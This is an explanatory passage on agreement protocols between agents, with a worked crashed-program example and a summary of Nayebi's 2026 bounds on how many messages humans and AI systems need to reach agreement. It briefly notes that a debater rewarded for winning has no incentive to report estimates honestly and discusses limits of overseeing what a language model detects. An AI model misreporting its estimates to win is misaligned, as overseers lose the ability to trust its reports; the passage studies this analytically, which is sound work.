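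Suppose a program has crashed, and there are nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9. Causes 3 and 4 are coding errors. Ruth's test tells her whether the cause is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Sam's test tells him whether it is among 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's test works. The actual cause is 1, and they announce how likely a coding error is:

1. Ruth says one third. Sam can rule out 7–9, because she would then have said zero.
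2. Sam says one half. Ruth learns that the cause is among 1–4, because he would have said zero for 5 or 6.
3. Ruth says one third again. If the cause were 4, she would now be certain of a coding error, so Sam can rule out 4.
4. Sam says one third, and they agree.

Sam changes his estimate because Ruth repeats hers. Unlike the emails in Rubinstein's game, the announcements are public and always arrive, so each one immediately adds to common knowledge.

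Agreement doesn't guarantee that the agents have used all their evidence. Suppose Ruth sees one fair coin toss, Sam sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the probability at one half, and they learn nothing by repeating that estimate, although together they have the answer. An overseer should therefore ask for the evidence as well as the estimates. The procedure also assumes that agents announce their estimates honestly, which a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to do.

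Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior, which matters when people and AI systems start from different assumptions. A group of $N$ agents discusses $M$ questions, each with up to $D$ possible states. The agents have to bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of one another, with a total probability of failure of at most $\delta$. They exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, adopt that prior and continue until they agree. Leaving out constant factors, the number of messages they need is at most about

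$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

For one question with 1,000 states and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this comes to about 1.3 million messages for two agents and 48 billion for nine. These are upper limits, and the agents may need far fewer messages. Letting them send precise numbers instead of just "high", "medium" or "low" doesn't help. Nayebi also proves that every method needs at least about $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in the worst case, or roughly 13 for the two agents and 270 for the nine. For a natural class of methods in which no single message changes beliefs much, the lower limit also grows in proportion to $D$ and to how far apart the priors are. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state, $D$ is over a billion.

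Those limits assume agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also studies agents who have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and the time limit then grows exponentially with $D$. If the agents' conversation has to pass for one between ideal reasoners, the limit for Nayebi's method is a number with about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents who share a prior and need only very rough agreement on one question. A simpler method might do much better. But any method that relies on sampling will have trouble with rare dangers, because two agents who differ only about something with a probability of one in a million need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi therefore recommends that people and AI systems concentrate on a few objectives and on the cases that matter most for safety.

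Nayebi's agents still need common knowledge of how each agent's evidence divides up the possible states, even though they don't need a common prior. Ruth can learn something from Sam's "one half" only because she knows what his test can detect, and he can learn from her reply only because he knows that she knows it. An overseer can publish the design of a test in advance, but she can't publish in advance what a language model will happen to detect in a program.
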